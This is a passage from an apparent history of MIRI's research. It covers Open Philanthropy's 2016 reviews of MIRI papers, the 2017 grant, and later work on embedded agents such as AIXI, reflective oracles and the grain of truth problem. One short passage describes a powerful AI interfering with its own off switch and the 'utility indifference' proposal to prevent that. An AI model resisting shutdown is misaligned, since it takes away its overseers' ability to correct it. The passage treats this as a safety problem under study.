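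The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on a program that updates itself. They also seemed not to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares agreed. Kumar was leading a follow-up project to address this, but progress was slow because HOL needed further development. Soares wrote that the purpose was to encourage specialists in software verification to develop tools that could handle systems that change themselves.

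Open Philanthropy's advisers respected the work but doubted that it would matter for safety. One called it the most impressive MIRI paper they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual for safety research. Both expected future AI to reason by rules of thumb, or by trained habits whose reliability people would have to test, rather than by proving theorems about itself. Soares replied that a rule of thumb approximates something, and that if the ideal version fails when it reasons about itself, the approximation will probably fail too. This is a reasonable argument for studying the ideal version, but it doesn't show that practical systems would run into the same obstacle. Soares himself pointed out that people trust their own reasoning most of the time.

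### Patterns among unproved claims

The second paper was *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016). A fully coherent reasoner already knows every theorem, so researchers had looked for programs whose probabilities become coherent only in the limit. But a program can meet that requirement just by waiting for proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required the program to detect patterns earlier. Suppose a fast method lists claims in groups of three, and exactly one claim in each group is provably true. The sum of the program's probabilities for the *n*th group on step *n* must approach 1 as *n* grows, even if the proofs become far too long to find. Two further conditions require that the probabilities of contradictions approach 0 and that, in a list where each claim implies the next, the probabilities approach a limit. Among other useful results, the paper shows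 that if a fast method lists only theorems, a program meeting these conditions comes to give them probabilities near 1.

The paper includes an algorithm that meets the conditions. On step *n* it runs many randomly chosen programs and treats their output as claims. It discards a program's claims if it finds a proof, up to 2ⁿ symbols long, that they contradict what it has already accepted. The probability of a claim is the chance that the algorithm accepts it.

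One external reviewer, who worked on how to make good decisions with limited computing power, pointed out that the algorithm's running time is double-exponential. On step 10, it must consider proofs of up to 1,024 symbols. Even in an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ strings of that length, a number with 309 digits. The reviewer found it odd that the paper did not discuss this, since its subject was what to believe when computation is scarce.

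This reviewer also objected that Garrabrant and colleagues had not explained why these particular conditions were the right ones. A person who had to decide quickly would use the probability from an early step, and would probably have no way to tell how far it was from the final value. The reviewer saw no obvious way to include what the person already believed, and found it unclear whether the final probability of a claim that the axioms neither prove nor refute would mean anything useful. The reviewer also wanted a comparison with E. M. Gold's research from the 1960s on learning a language in the limit, which computer scientists had largely replaced with Leslie Valiant's theory of learning to a good approximation with high probability.

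The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" either, and noted that the paper did not cite research on proof complexity. The reviewer also asked for a natural example in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier ones don't.

Soares accepted that the lack of examples was a weakness and supplied one. The usual axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat these as independent claims and so give zero probability to all of them being true. A reasoner using such a method cannot suppose that arithmetic is true and reason from there. The new algorithm gives a positive probability to all of the axioms being true. On running time, Soares replied that existing theories of ideal prediction could not be computed at all, so he took "doubly exponential" to mean mainly "computable", which he saw as progress.

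An adviser's more basic worry was that meeting the paper's conditions would not make a system safe. Such a system could be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the mistake after more computation, while a system that misses some patterns may be safe if it is as uncertain as it should be. The adviser preferred research on existing systems, such as a correction that researchers had recently found for Q-learning, a common training method that makes programs overestimate their future rewards. Soares agreed that this was good research, but expected other people to do it without MIRI's help.

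### Forecasts with growing delays

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a program that learns to predict long computations by watching shorter ones finish. The longer a computation takes, the longer the program must wait to check its prediction. Computer scientists usually judge a forecaster by comparing its total losses with those of its rivals, and the paper shows that long delays can make this comparison misleading.

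In its main example, forecasters predict a series of fair coin tosses. They predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on. They don't learn how a coin landed until they have made all their predictions for it. The loss on each prediction is the square of the error, so an honest forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 50 per cent loses 0.25 every time. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses nothing when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails. After three coins and 111 predictions, their total losses might be:

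Honest forecaster, however the coins land: 111 × 0.25 = 27.75

Gambler, if they land tails, tails, heads: 1 + 10 + 0 = 11

Gambler, if they land heads, heads, tails: 0 + 0 + 100 = 100

Each coin counts for more than all the earlier ones together, so the gambler takes the lead whenever the latest coin lands heads, however many predictions have been made. The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters only on a subset of their predictions, each made after they have learned the result of the previous one. In this example that means at most one prediction per coin, and the honest forecaster eventually proves better. If one of the forecasters makes the best possible predictions, EvOp's predictions come to match them. The paper gives limits on how long this takes, but adds that calling them weak "is an understatement".

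One external reviewer found several gaps in the main proof. The proof treated a quantity that depended on future observations as if it depended only on past ones. It applied an inequality that holds for a fixed number to a random one. It also assumed, without showing it, that certain variables form a Markov chain, meaning that each depends on the past only through the one just before it. The reviewer therefore could not confirm the results, but suspected that considerable effort could repair the proof.

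Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the paper, posted clarifications, and MIRI updated the paper. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. He had also said that serious technical flaws would surprise him. The reviewer did not call the result incorrect, but did say that the proof failed to establish it.

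The same reviewer complained that the paper introduced its own notation when an existing framework would have done, omitted a relevant paper by Kent Quanrud and Daniel Khashabi, and wrongly described another group's results as limited to bounded delays. The revised paper cites Quanrud and Khashabi, but still describes the other group's delays as bounded. Soares admitted that the notation was stranger than it had to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield".

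In one exchange, Soares had the stronger argument. The reviewer asked why the authors had not tried the simplest standard method, which averages the forecasters' predictions and gives less weight to forecasters with larger losses. Soares answered that the coin example shows why this fails. In a basic version of the method, each extra unit of loss divides a forecaster's weight by about 2.7. If the coins land tails, tails, heads, the gambler's losses are 16.75 lower than the honest forecaster's, so the gambler gets about 19 million times the weight. The method then predicts heads with near certainty for the next thousand predictions, all about a fair coin.

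The second external reviewer wrote that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two", because the paper showed only that its algorithm finishes in finite time. That description undersells the paper, whose main theorem is about matching the best forecaster. The first reviewer thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. Even so, Soares agreed with nearly everything in the second review, including that the algorithm was easy to come up with. He later said in an online discussion that the proof had taken less than a week.

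This reviewer also doubted the coin example, arguing that the honest forecaster does as well as anyone in expectation. That is true when the forecaster is compared with the rival who would do best on average. The revised paper instead compares each forecaster with whichever rival did best on the actual tosses, and the honest forecaster often does badly by that measure. Each side was right under its own definition, and a clearer paper might have prevented the dispute.

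### How well Soares predicted the reviews

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, had asked Soares for the probability that external reviewers would find each paper good, bad or "meh".

| Paper | Forecast: good | Forecast: "meh" | Forecast: bad | What the external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | One very favourable review |
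| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two unfavourable reviews |

Soares expected most readers not to understand the first paper and a few to dismiss it because of Gödel's theorem. The reviewer understood it well and explained why Gödel's theorem was no objection. For "Inductive Coherence", Soares expected comments like those MIRI had already received from IJCAI, a large AI conference. He thought most reviewers would call the paper well written and correct, but say that the mathematics might not be hard and the problem was unclear. This was close to what happened.

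Soares did not think the second and third papers were compelling on their own. They interested MIRI because each had achieved something the other lacked. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relationships between claims, but there was no reason to think it would assign a probability of one-tenth to a distant digit of pi being a 7. The methods in "Asymptotic Convergence" were meant to learn such frequencies, but were not guaranteed to give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest ways of doing the two things turned out to be incompatible. The later algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does both, and MIRI (2016) wrote that the two papers had led directly to it.

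The external reviewers could hardly have taken this into account, because each was judging a single paper and logical induction was still confidential. But reviewers assess what a paper establishes, and neither paper established that the two approaches could be combined. MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and found most of the criticisms reasonable. It suggested that its writing might have been weak, or that the papers alone did not contain enough for anyone to judge their importance.

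### Mistakes and disagreements

The gaps in the proof and the missing references would be mistakes in any mathematical field. A colleague who specialised in online learning, the branch of computer science that studies forecasters of this kind, would probably have caught them before publication. Kumar, a major contributor to HOL, provided that sort of knowledge for the paper the reviewers liked best. The reviewer noted that one of the authors had been involved in some of the earlier work it built on. Levinstein had played a similar role for FDT, though two cases don't prove that a specialist co-author makes the difference.

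Most of the other objections came from a disagreement about what would count as progress. One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence", who had also skimmed two or three other MIRI papers, described their authors as "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area and was working on a related problem. Another reviewer called it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to use unlimited computing power to answer a question about not having enough of it. Computer scientists expected an answer to address what a limited reasoner could actually compute.

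MIRI's researchers started with an ideal that no computer could reach and looked for the nearest thing a computer could reach in principle. Soares wrote that MIRI deliberately chose problems that did not suit the field's established methods, because other researchers had probably overlooked such problems. The reviewers' objections about speed could not refute that strategy, but the reviewers were entitled to ask what a reader who did not accept it would learn from the papers.

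Yudkowsky also objected to judging the work by its difficulty. Open Philanthropy had asked the reviewers how long someone else would need to derive each result, which is a common way to judge technical work. In an email written before the reviews, Yudkowsky argued that a hard-looking proof from MIRI meant that its researchers were "flailing around". He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have cores so simple that a reviewer would think anyone could have found them. Simple ideas can be important, as Vickrey's argument for honest bidding is, though it takes only a few lines. But economists can see what that argument is good for, and the reviewers could not see what these two papers were good for.

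Soares and the advisers disagreed on two questions about AI itself, which reviewing a proof could not settle. They agreed that the builders of the first very capable systems would probably not understand in depth how those systems reason. But Soares was more pessimistic than the advisers about making such systems safe without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

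### The decision in 2016

Open Philanthropy concluded that, except for the HOL paper, the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Reviewers disagreed sharply about the unpublished draft, Vadim Kosoy's "Optimal Predictors". The output as a whole was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and the advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. University departments provide supervision, and a supervisor might have corrected several of the faults that reviewers found, such as the missing references.

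Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might support. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some still thought versions of it could be valuable, and Christiano, who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

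Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. That was still the largest grant MIRI had received, and much of the reasoning behind it had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been early to explain the alignment problem, had drawn other people into the field, and had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought its own judgement might be wrong and that it was useful to have some researchers whose approach was unlike everyone else's.

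It also thought MIRI had too little contact with universities and almost no practical experience with machine learning. It believed MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI.

### The larger grant in 2017

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, but it changed its position after one and awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives as the first reason a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. It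 had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

The new grant was $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum that Open Philanthropy had decided against giving in 2016. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, this was about half of MIRI's expected budget, and the grant depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

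One enthusiastic expert thus helped change a decision informed by about a dozen reviewers. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can act on a small chance of a large benefit much more easily than a hiring committee with a single post to fill, particularly when few others are funding the same work.

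MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that explains the unfavourable reviews, they were weak evidence of poor work, but outsiders would also have had no way to recognise good work. The favourable review of logical induction suggests that they sometimes could, once MIRI had a stronger result and had written it up in full.

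### What such a small sample can show

The five results were not a random sample and did not cover the whole field. Four concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned reflection, so the computer scientists did not assess FDT or UDT. The preference for newer staff and recent work also excluded the FairBot paper, which Christiano had co-written. Each finished paper had one or two external reviewers, whose estimates of difficulty could differ by weeks. The strongest of the five results had no external review in 2016.

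Soares and Open Philanthropy also disagreed about a paper that the reviewers never saw. Soares had counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as parts of one result, which left room in his list of five for "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", about agents that learn to predict one another. Open Philanthropy counted the first two papers separately and did not include the third. Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a refereed conference, had accepted the omitted paper, and Soares put its chance of impressing external reviewers above 40 per cent, higher than for any of the papers they received.

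A critic of MIRI later argued online that it should have submitted the papers that were best by academic standards. Soares replied that MIRI had submitted the grain of truth paper, but that Open Philanthropy had decided not to review it because it did not meet other criteria. He blamed a misunderstanding. When he forecast poor reviews for the other papers, he had meant to warn that they were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability. He believed that Open Philanthropy had thought he was questioning only the value of external reviews, and so had continued to rely on its advisers' opinions of those papers.

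Including the omitted paper would probably have improved the overall impression, since conference referees had already approved it. But it would not have removed the faults in the other two papers, which MIRI itself had put forward as among its most important recent work. It also would not have answered the advisers' doubts about whether such research would help make AI safe.

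## Was there room for embedded agency in AI research?

AI researchers already had a mathematical theory of an ideal agent when MIRI turned to research. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000 and later named the agent AIXI. MIRI's researchers learned from AIXI as a model and used it as an example of what was missing, so they shared a subject with at least some academic computer scientists.

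### How AIXI chooses

AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It tries to collect as much reward as it can by the last cycle, m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the rule for its action in cycle k on one line. In slightly simplified notation it is:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

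The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that takes in AIXI's actions and outputs observations and rewards, so it is a complete hypothesis about how the environment works. The last sum includes only programs that fit both what AIXI has seen so far and one possible future. A program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler hypotheses count for more. AIXI learns by dropping programs that contradict what it observes. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums represent AIXI's plan to choose the best action in each remaining cycle, averaging over what the environment might do next.

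Suppose that only two programs still fit, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. AIXI can press one of two buttons. In both programs the left button always pays 1. The right button always pays nothing in the shorter program and 5 in the longer one. If AIXI has one press left, the expected rewards are:

Left: 1

Right: 8/9 × 0 + 1/9 × 5 = 0.56

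If it has ten presses left, pressing the right button once will reveal which program is correct:

Left every time: 10

Right first, then the better button: 8/9 × 9 + 1/9 × 50 = 13.56

AIXI therefore presses the left button if it has one press and tries the right button if it has ten, without needing a separate rule about when to experiment. Hutter argued that AIXI was a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem because it could learn any task that an agent can learn.

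### What the model leaves out

In the abstract of the original AIXI paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter calls the model's uncomputability its major drawback. Some programs run forever without producing any output, and no method can identify all of them, so no computer can calculate AIXI's sum over programs exactly. A version restricted to programs of limited length and running time is computable, but Hutter described it in 2012 as still intractable.

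A faster computer would not help with the other omissions. AIXI affects its environment only through its actions, and nothing in the environment can overwrite its decision rule. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". They add that a large enough environment might contain copies of the agent, and then no single channel would connect the agent to the world.

Every program in the formula has to supply an observation and a reward for each remaining cycle, so none of them describes a world in which the agent no longer exists. The closest is a program that gives zero reward from some point on. A robot controlled by AIXI might therefore not treat dismantling its own computer as especially dangerous, unless past rewards had taught it to avoid such actions.

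AIXI also has no hypothesis that describes another AIXI, because its hypotheses are all programs that a computer could run, and AIXI is not. If two AIXIs meet, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has a hypothesis that describes its environment correctly. The theorems showing that AIXI learns to predict its environment then no longer apply.

### An agent made of cells

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. Neither worked at MIRI; Orseau was at an agricultural college in Paris and Ring was at an AI institute near Lugano.

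"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" (Orseau and Ring, 2012) places the agent inside its environment in two steps. The first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. In each cycle the agent proposes a program for the next cycle, and the environment determines which program it gets. The agent can then predict, for example, that its owners will update its code, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. After this step, an outside machine of unlimited power still runs the program. In the second step the environment runs the program instead, so the agent has only as much computing power as the environment provides.

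After that, the only choice left is the agent's initial program. Orseau and Ring limited its length and defined the best program as the one with the highest expected utility under ρ, which gives the probabilities of how the world will develop from there.

Orseau and Ring illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and one pattern inside the square is its "heart". Utility is 1 for each step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it might have to detect and avoid gliders. The agent's boundary can blur as soon as the cells begin to interact, so they could ask what it means for an agent to die, a question that couldn't be expressed in the standard framework.

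The pair won the award for best idea at the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence, a small specialist meeting, according to MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). But the definition is of little use without ρ, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the framework has no way to calculate ρ. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubted that a model with so few assumptions was a useful theory of intelligence.

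Fallenstein and Soares took up the framework in a 2014 MIRI working paper. They found that an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the world can put off an important task forever. Every day it can prove that a later version will do the task, so it never does it itself.

### The grain of truth problem

MIRI's researchers had more success with the problem of equals, which game theorists had already stated precisely. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and start with probabilities for the strategies the others might use. If every player gives the others' actual strategies some probability above zero, however small, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs, the players come close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called that small probability a grain of truth.

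*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which this condition is easy to meet. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each considers only strategies that cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about the other's t, its best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect. This response is itself one of the strategies the other player considers.

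Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Once it is added, the best response is no longer on the list. Adding that response changes the other player's beliefs and therefore their best response, which may not be on the list either. Including every strategy a computer could follow doesn't solve the problem, because no computer could then work out the best response. Before 2016, researchers had found only small lists with a grain of truth, and several proofs showed that larger ones could not have certain desirable properties.

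### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had introduced in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle can answer these questions only about programs that don't consult it. Programs that consult it require a second, stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it.

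Each question to the oracle is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability above a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if it does, and no if the program outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p. If the probability of a 1 is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

That last rule removes a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one-half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

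An agent can use the oracle to choose. Suppose that cooperating has an expected value of 0.7 and defecting 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with this probability:

(0.7 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.6

The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above one-half, and cooperates because the answer is yes. If defecting were better, the answer would be no, and if the two were equally good, either answer would be acceptable. The agent can make this comparison even when calculating the two values exactly would never finish. It is therefore a program that consults the oracle, like the programs it has beliefs about, and needs no more computational power than they have. Two such agents are each among the programs the other has beliefs about, so each has a grain of truth.

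Leike and colleagues proved that if the agents know the game, they can all have strategies that are best responses to one another. If they must also learn what game they are in, Bayesian agents can keep playing suboptimal strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three and could win them all by always showing heads. But the first player may never find that out if it starts out nearly certain that any change of habit will end all future reward.

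Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. Agents that do this explore enough to learn, and the probability that each agent's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1.

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed how to approximate one. At stage k, their algorithm gives provisional answers to the first k questions, as probabilities in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs those questions are about for up to k steps to check that the answers are consistent, and backtracks if they are not. The answers converge, though nobody can tell when they are close to their final values. Leike and colleagues call the solution "purely theoretical".

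A refereed AI conference still accepted it. Taylor and Fallenstein worked at MIRI, while Leike was at the Australian National University, where his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), presents the same result. So a student could earn a doctorate partly for this kind of work. It helped that economists had posed the problem in a leading journal and that Hutter had included it in a list of open questions in 2009. The paper has a table that translates AI terms into game-theory terms. Unlike "Inductive Coherence", it did not have to persuade anyone that the question mattered.

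### What machine learning rewarded

Acceptance at a conference did not bring the work into the mainstream. In 2012 Hutter reported that an approximation of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. He thought it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind published a single method that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, many of them to a human standard. They used a neural network and did not derive their method from AIXI.

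Other groups could compare their scores with DeepMind's and try to beat them, but a theory of embedded agents had no scores to report because nobody could run it. Hutter had given a similar explanation for the neglect of foundations, saying that most people in AI are computer scientists who care mainly about algorithms and can build a system for a specific task without defining intelligence.

### Dewey's assessment

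In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who had taken part in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent designs", the largest group of topics in MIRI's agenda. He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory descriptions of how an AI system should reason. But he gave the research roughly a 25 per cent chance of applying to early advanced AI systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair an AI system, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work.

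He also found fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would have expected if the research were very promising. Given both points, he estimated a 20 per cent chance that a mature version would significantly help people build safe AI, if they did little other safety research. He thought it about 75 per cent likely that other approaches were more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent, but he still wanted some of the work to continue because few others would fund it.

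Dewey thought that MIRI's position outside the academic system and its unfamiliar writing style did not fully explain why AI researchers had stayed away. The 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and in several cases some of them had thought the work new and impressive. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how a machine could learn what people value. Dewey did accept the explanation for philosophers. From conversations with a very small number of them, he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance, so he attributed its lack of support to social dynamics and poor communication. (Schwarz, who studied FDT closely, thought it was wrong.)

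That last comparison is informative because the organisation and its reputation were the same in both cases. Machine learning already had methods for learning what people value, but AI researchers had no method for giving a program a theory of itself.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's aims with the work of Shannon, Turing and Pearl. He did not expect each open problem to correspond to a particular disaster, but thought early design decisions could be hard to reverse. His example was a choice made in the early 1970s about how the programming language C would store text. That choice was still causing security flaws decades later.

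Others questioned Dewey's evidence. One commenter noted that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Another, who had worked in machine learning for four years, thought AI researchers' silence about the work meant little because most had never encountered it. This is a fair objection to judging the work by its number of advocates, but it does not explain the unfavourable opinions of people who had read the papers.

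### Embedded agents in recent research

Work on the original problems has since appeared in mainstream machine learning. In 2023 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, published a paper on Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that is uncertain about its own rule for choosing actions. It predicts its own future behaviour and picks the action that would be best if that prediction were right. The proof that it learns to act optimally relied on the assumption that its actual rule was among those it considered, which is the grain of truth problem again. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, used reflective oracles to construct such an agent with consistent beliefs about itself.

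Wyeth and Hutter examined the simplest way to embed AIXI, treating its actions and observations as a single sequence and predicting both. People had usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter considered an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident of this pattern. But those sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. With a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1, the predictor can learn any deterministic environment. They called the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but considered its assumption of unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

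A larger project came from Google. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite Demski and Garrabrant for the idea of embedded agency and build on the theory of reflective oracles. Their agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, each containing the agent as well as its surroundings, so an agent's own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose an agent is 80 per cent sure that another player will make the same choice as it does. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma:

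Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent cooperates, and would do so whenever it was more than 75 per cent sure. Meulemans and colleagues also proved that a preference for simple hypotheses leads an agent to expect some similarity between agents. A program for a universe with two similar agents can be shorter because it can reuse the code they share.

They had to handle actions that an agent is certain it won't take, because a probability conditional on an event with probability zero is undefined. They require the agent to give every action some probability, which it does if one of its hypotheses is that the universe is completely random. The question "what if I took the $10?" is then meaningful, but the agent may still answer it incorrectly if it never takes the $10, which was also Garrabrant's worry about logical inductors.

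These researchers adopted both the vocabulary and the original problems. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) uses the idea more narrowly. It describes an agent as a small machine simulated inside its environment and proves that the agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state. This makes precise one part of embedded agency, that an agent is smaller than its world.

The recent work only somewhat weakens Dewey's finding about advocates. Hutter co-wrote the Self-AIXI paper, both papers with Wyeth and the Google paper, so they are not four independent signs of interest. Theorems about idealised agents also don't show that the research will make AI safer, which was the subject of Dewey's 10 per cent. But Dewey had expected AI researchers to take more interest if the theory applied to systems like those they were building. Meulemans and colleagues give this applicability as one of their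 reasons, because language models that act as agents also predict their own actions and the world's responses as one sequence.

The same consideration affected which decision theory they used. They chose a form of EDT, partly because language models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions. In a footnote they called FDT an important candidate, but set it aside because it was hard to formalise in their framework and not closely related to current prediction models.

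## Did the researchers stay outside universities by choice?

Jan Leike earned a doctorate partly for his work on the grain of truth problem, so a university could accommodate some of this research. MIRI's own researchers mostly worked outside universities, and they could afford to. Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI expected an income of $1.6 million to $2 million in 2016, even without Open Philanthropy's grant. MIRI's staff also gave reasons for preferring to work outside universities.

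### Strange branches

In his 2016 reply to Open Philanthropy's reviewers, Soares wrote that MIRI's problems were "often an awkward fit for academia", and that this was part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them. He thought MIRI had made its most interesting discoveries by picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning easy problems that did not suit standard methods. His examples included applying Löb's theorem to game theory and using causal graphs to represent links that are not causal.

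Universities were more open to unusual research than this suggests, since a leading economics journal had published Peters and Szentes's work on contracts and Gödel numbers.

Yudkowsky objected to academic standards for a different reason. In the email that Soares attached to his reply, Yudkowsky described a market in which people compete to look impressive, and so choose problems that let them produce difficult proofs. On that view, academics would undervalue the simple ideas that he expected to matter most for safety.

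One of his examples was the off switch of a powerful AI. People joke that it might be dangerous to be the person holding it, but it is harder to say exactly how to design a machine that won't interfere with it. Stuart Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", which means adjusting the machine's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone uses the switch. By Yudkowsky's account, the first version failed completely but was still a lot of progress, because it turned a joke into an open problem. Few journals would publish a failed solution to a problem that their readers had not yet recognised.

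In an online discussion after the reviews appeared, MIRI's staff added that a nonprofit could ignore the academic pressure to publish, and that if they recreated that pressure for themselves, they might as well work at a university. But they also said they planned to publish more papers at leading conferences and were submitting *Logical Induction* to journals.

MIRI chose mathematics in 2013 partly because it expected academics to take an interest. Few had done so by the time Soares and Yudkowsky gave these explanations. Both may have been sincere while also making the best of a situation they had not planned.

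### Posts, new terms and few papers

MIRI's researchers often announced results in forum posts. Its *November 2018 newsletter* (2018) listed several as new work, including "A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT", in two parts, and "When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well". Philosophers had been arguing for forty years about how causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are related, so the journals already had readers interested in these subjects.

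A forum post can appear on the day its author finishes it and get comments within hours, while a philosophy journal may take a year or more to publish a paper. But a philosopher who follows the journals is unlikely to find the post or cite it, and no referee makes its author compare the result with earlier work. A doctoral student who wanted to build on it would first have to persuade a supervisor that forum posts count as scholarly literature.

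The researchers also invented many of their own terms, such as "Vingean reflection" and "subjunctive dependence". In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) gave a reason that applies here. He thought isolated scientists had often done well in the early stages of a subject because they could find a new way to divide it up without "repeatedly translating ideas into the current language others are using".

But MIRI often left readers to do the translating. The reviewer who complained about unfamiliar notation in the paper on delayed forecasts was an expert in that kind of problem. Some of the new terms were also short-lived. "Inductive coherence" had been called "uniform coherence" in an earlier version of the paper, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers used both names.

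MIRI released ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, by its staff's count. Conferences on theorem proving, logic and uncertainty in AI accepted some of its work in those two years. But papers were not the researchers' main concern, and Soares said he was uncomfortable writing them. He knew of no venue in AI for a result of the form "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", where Y usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it.

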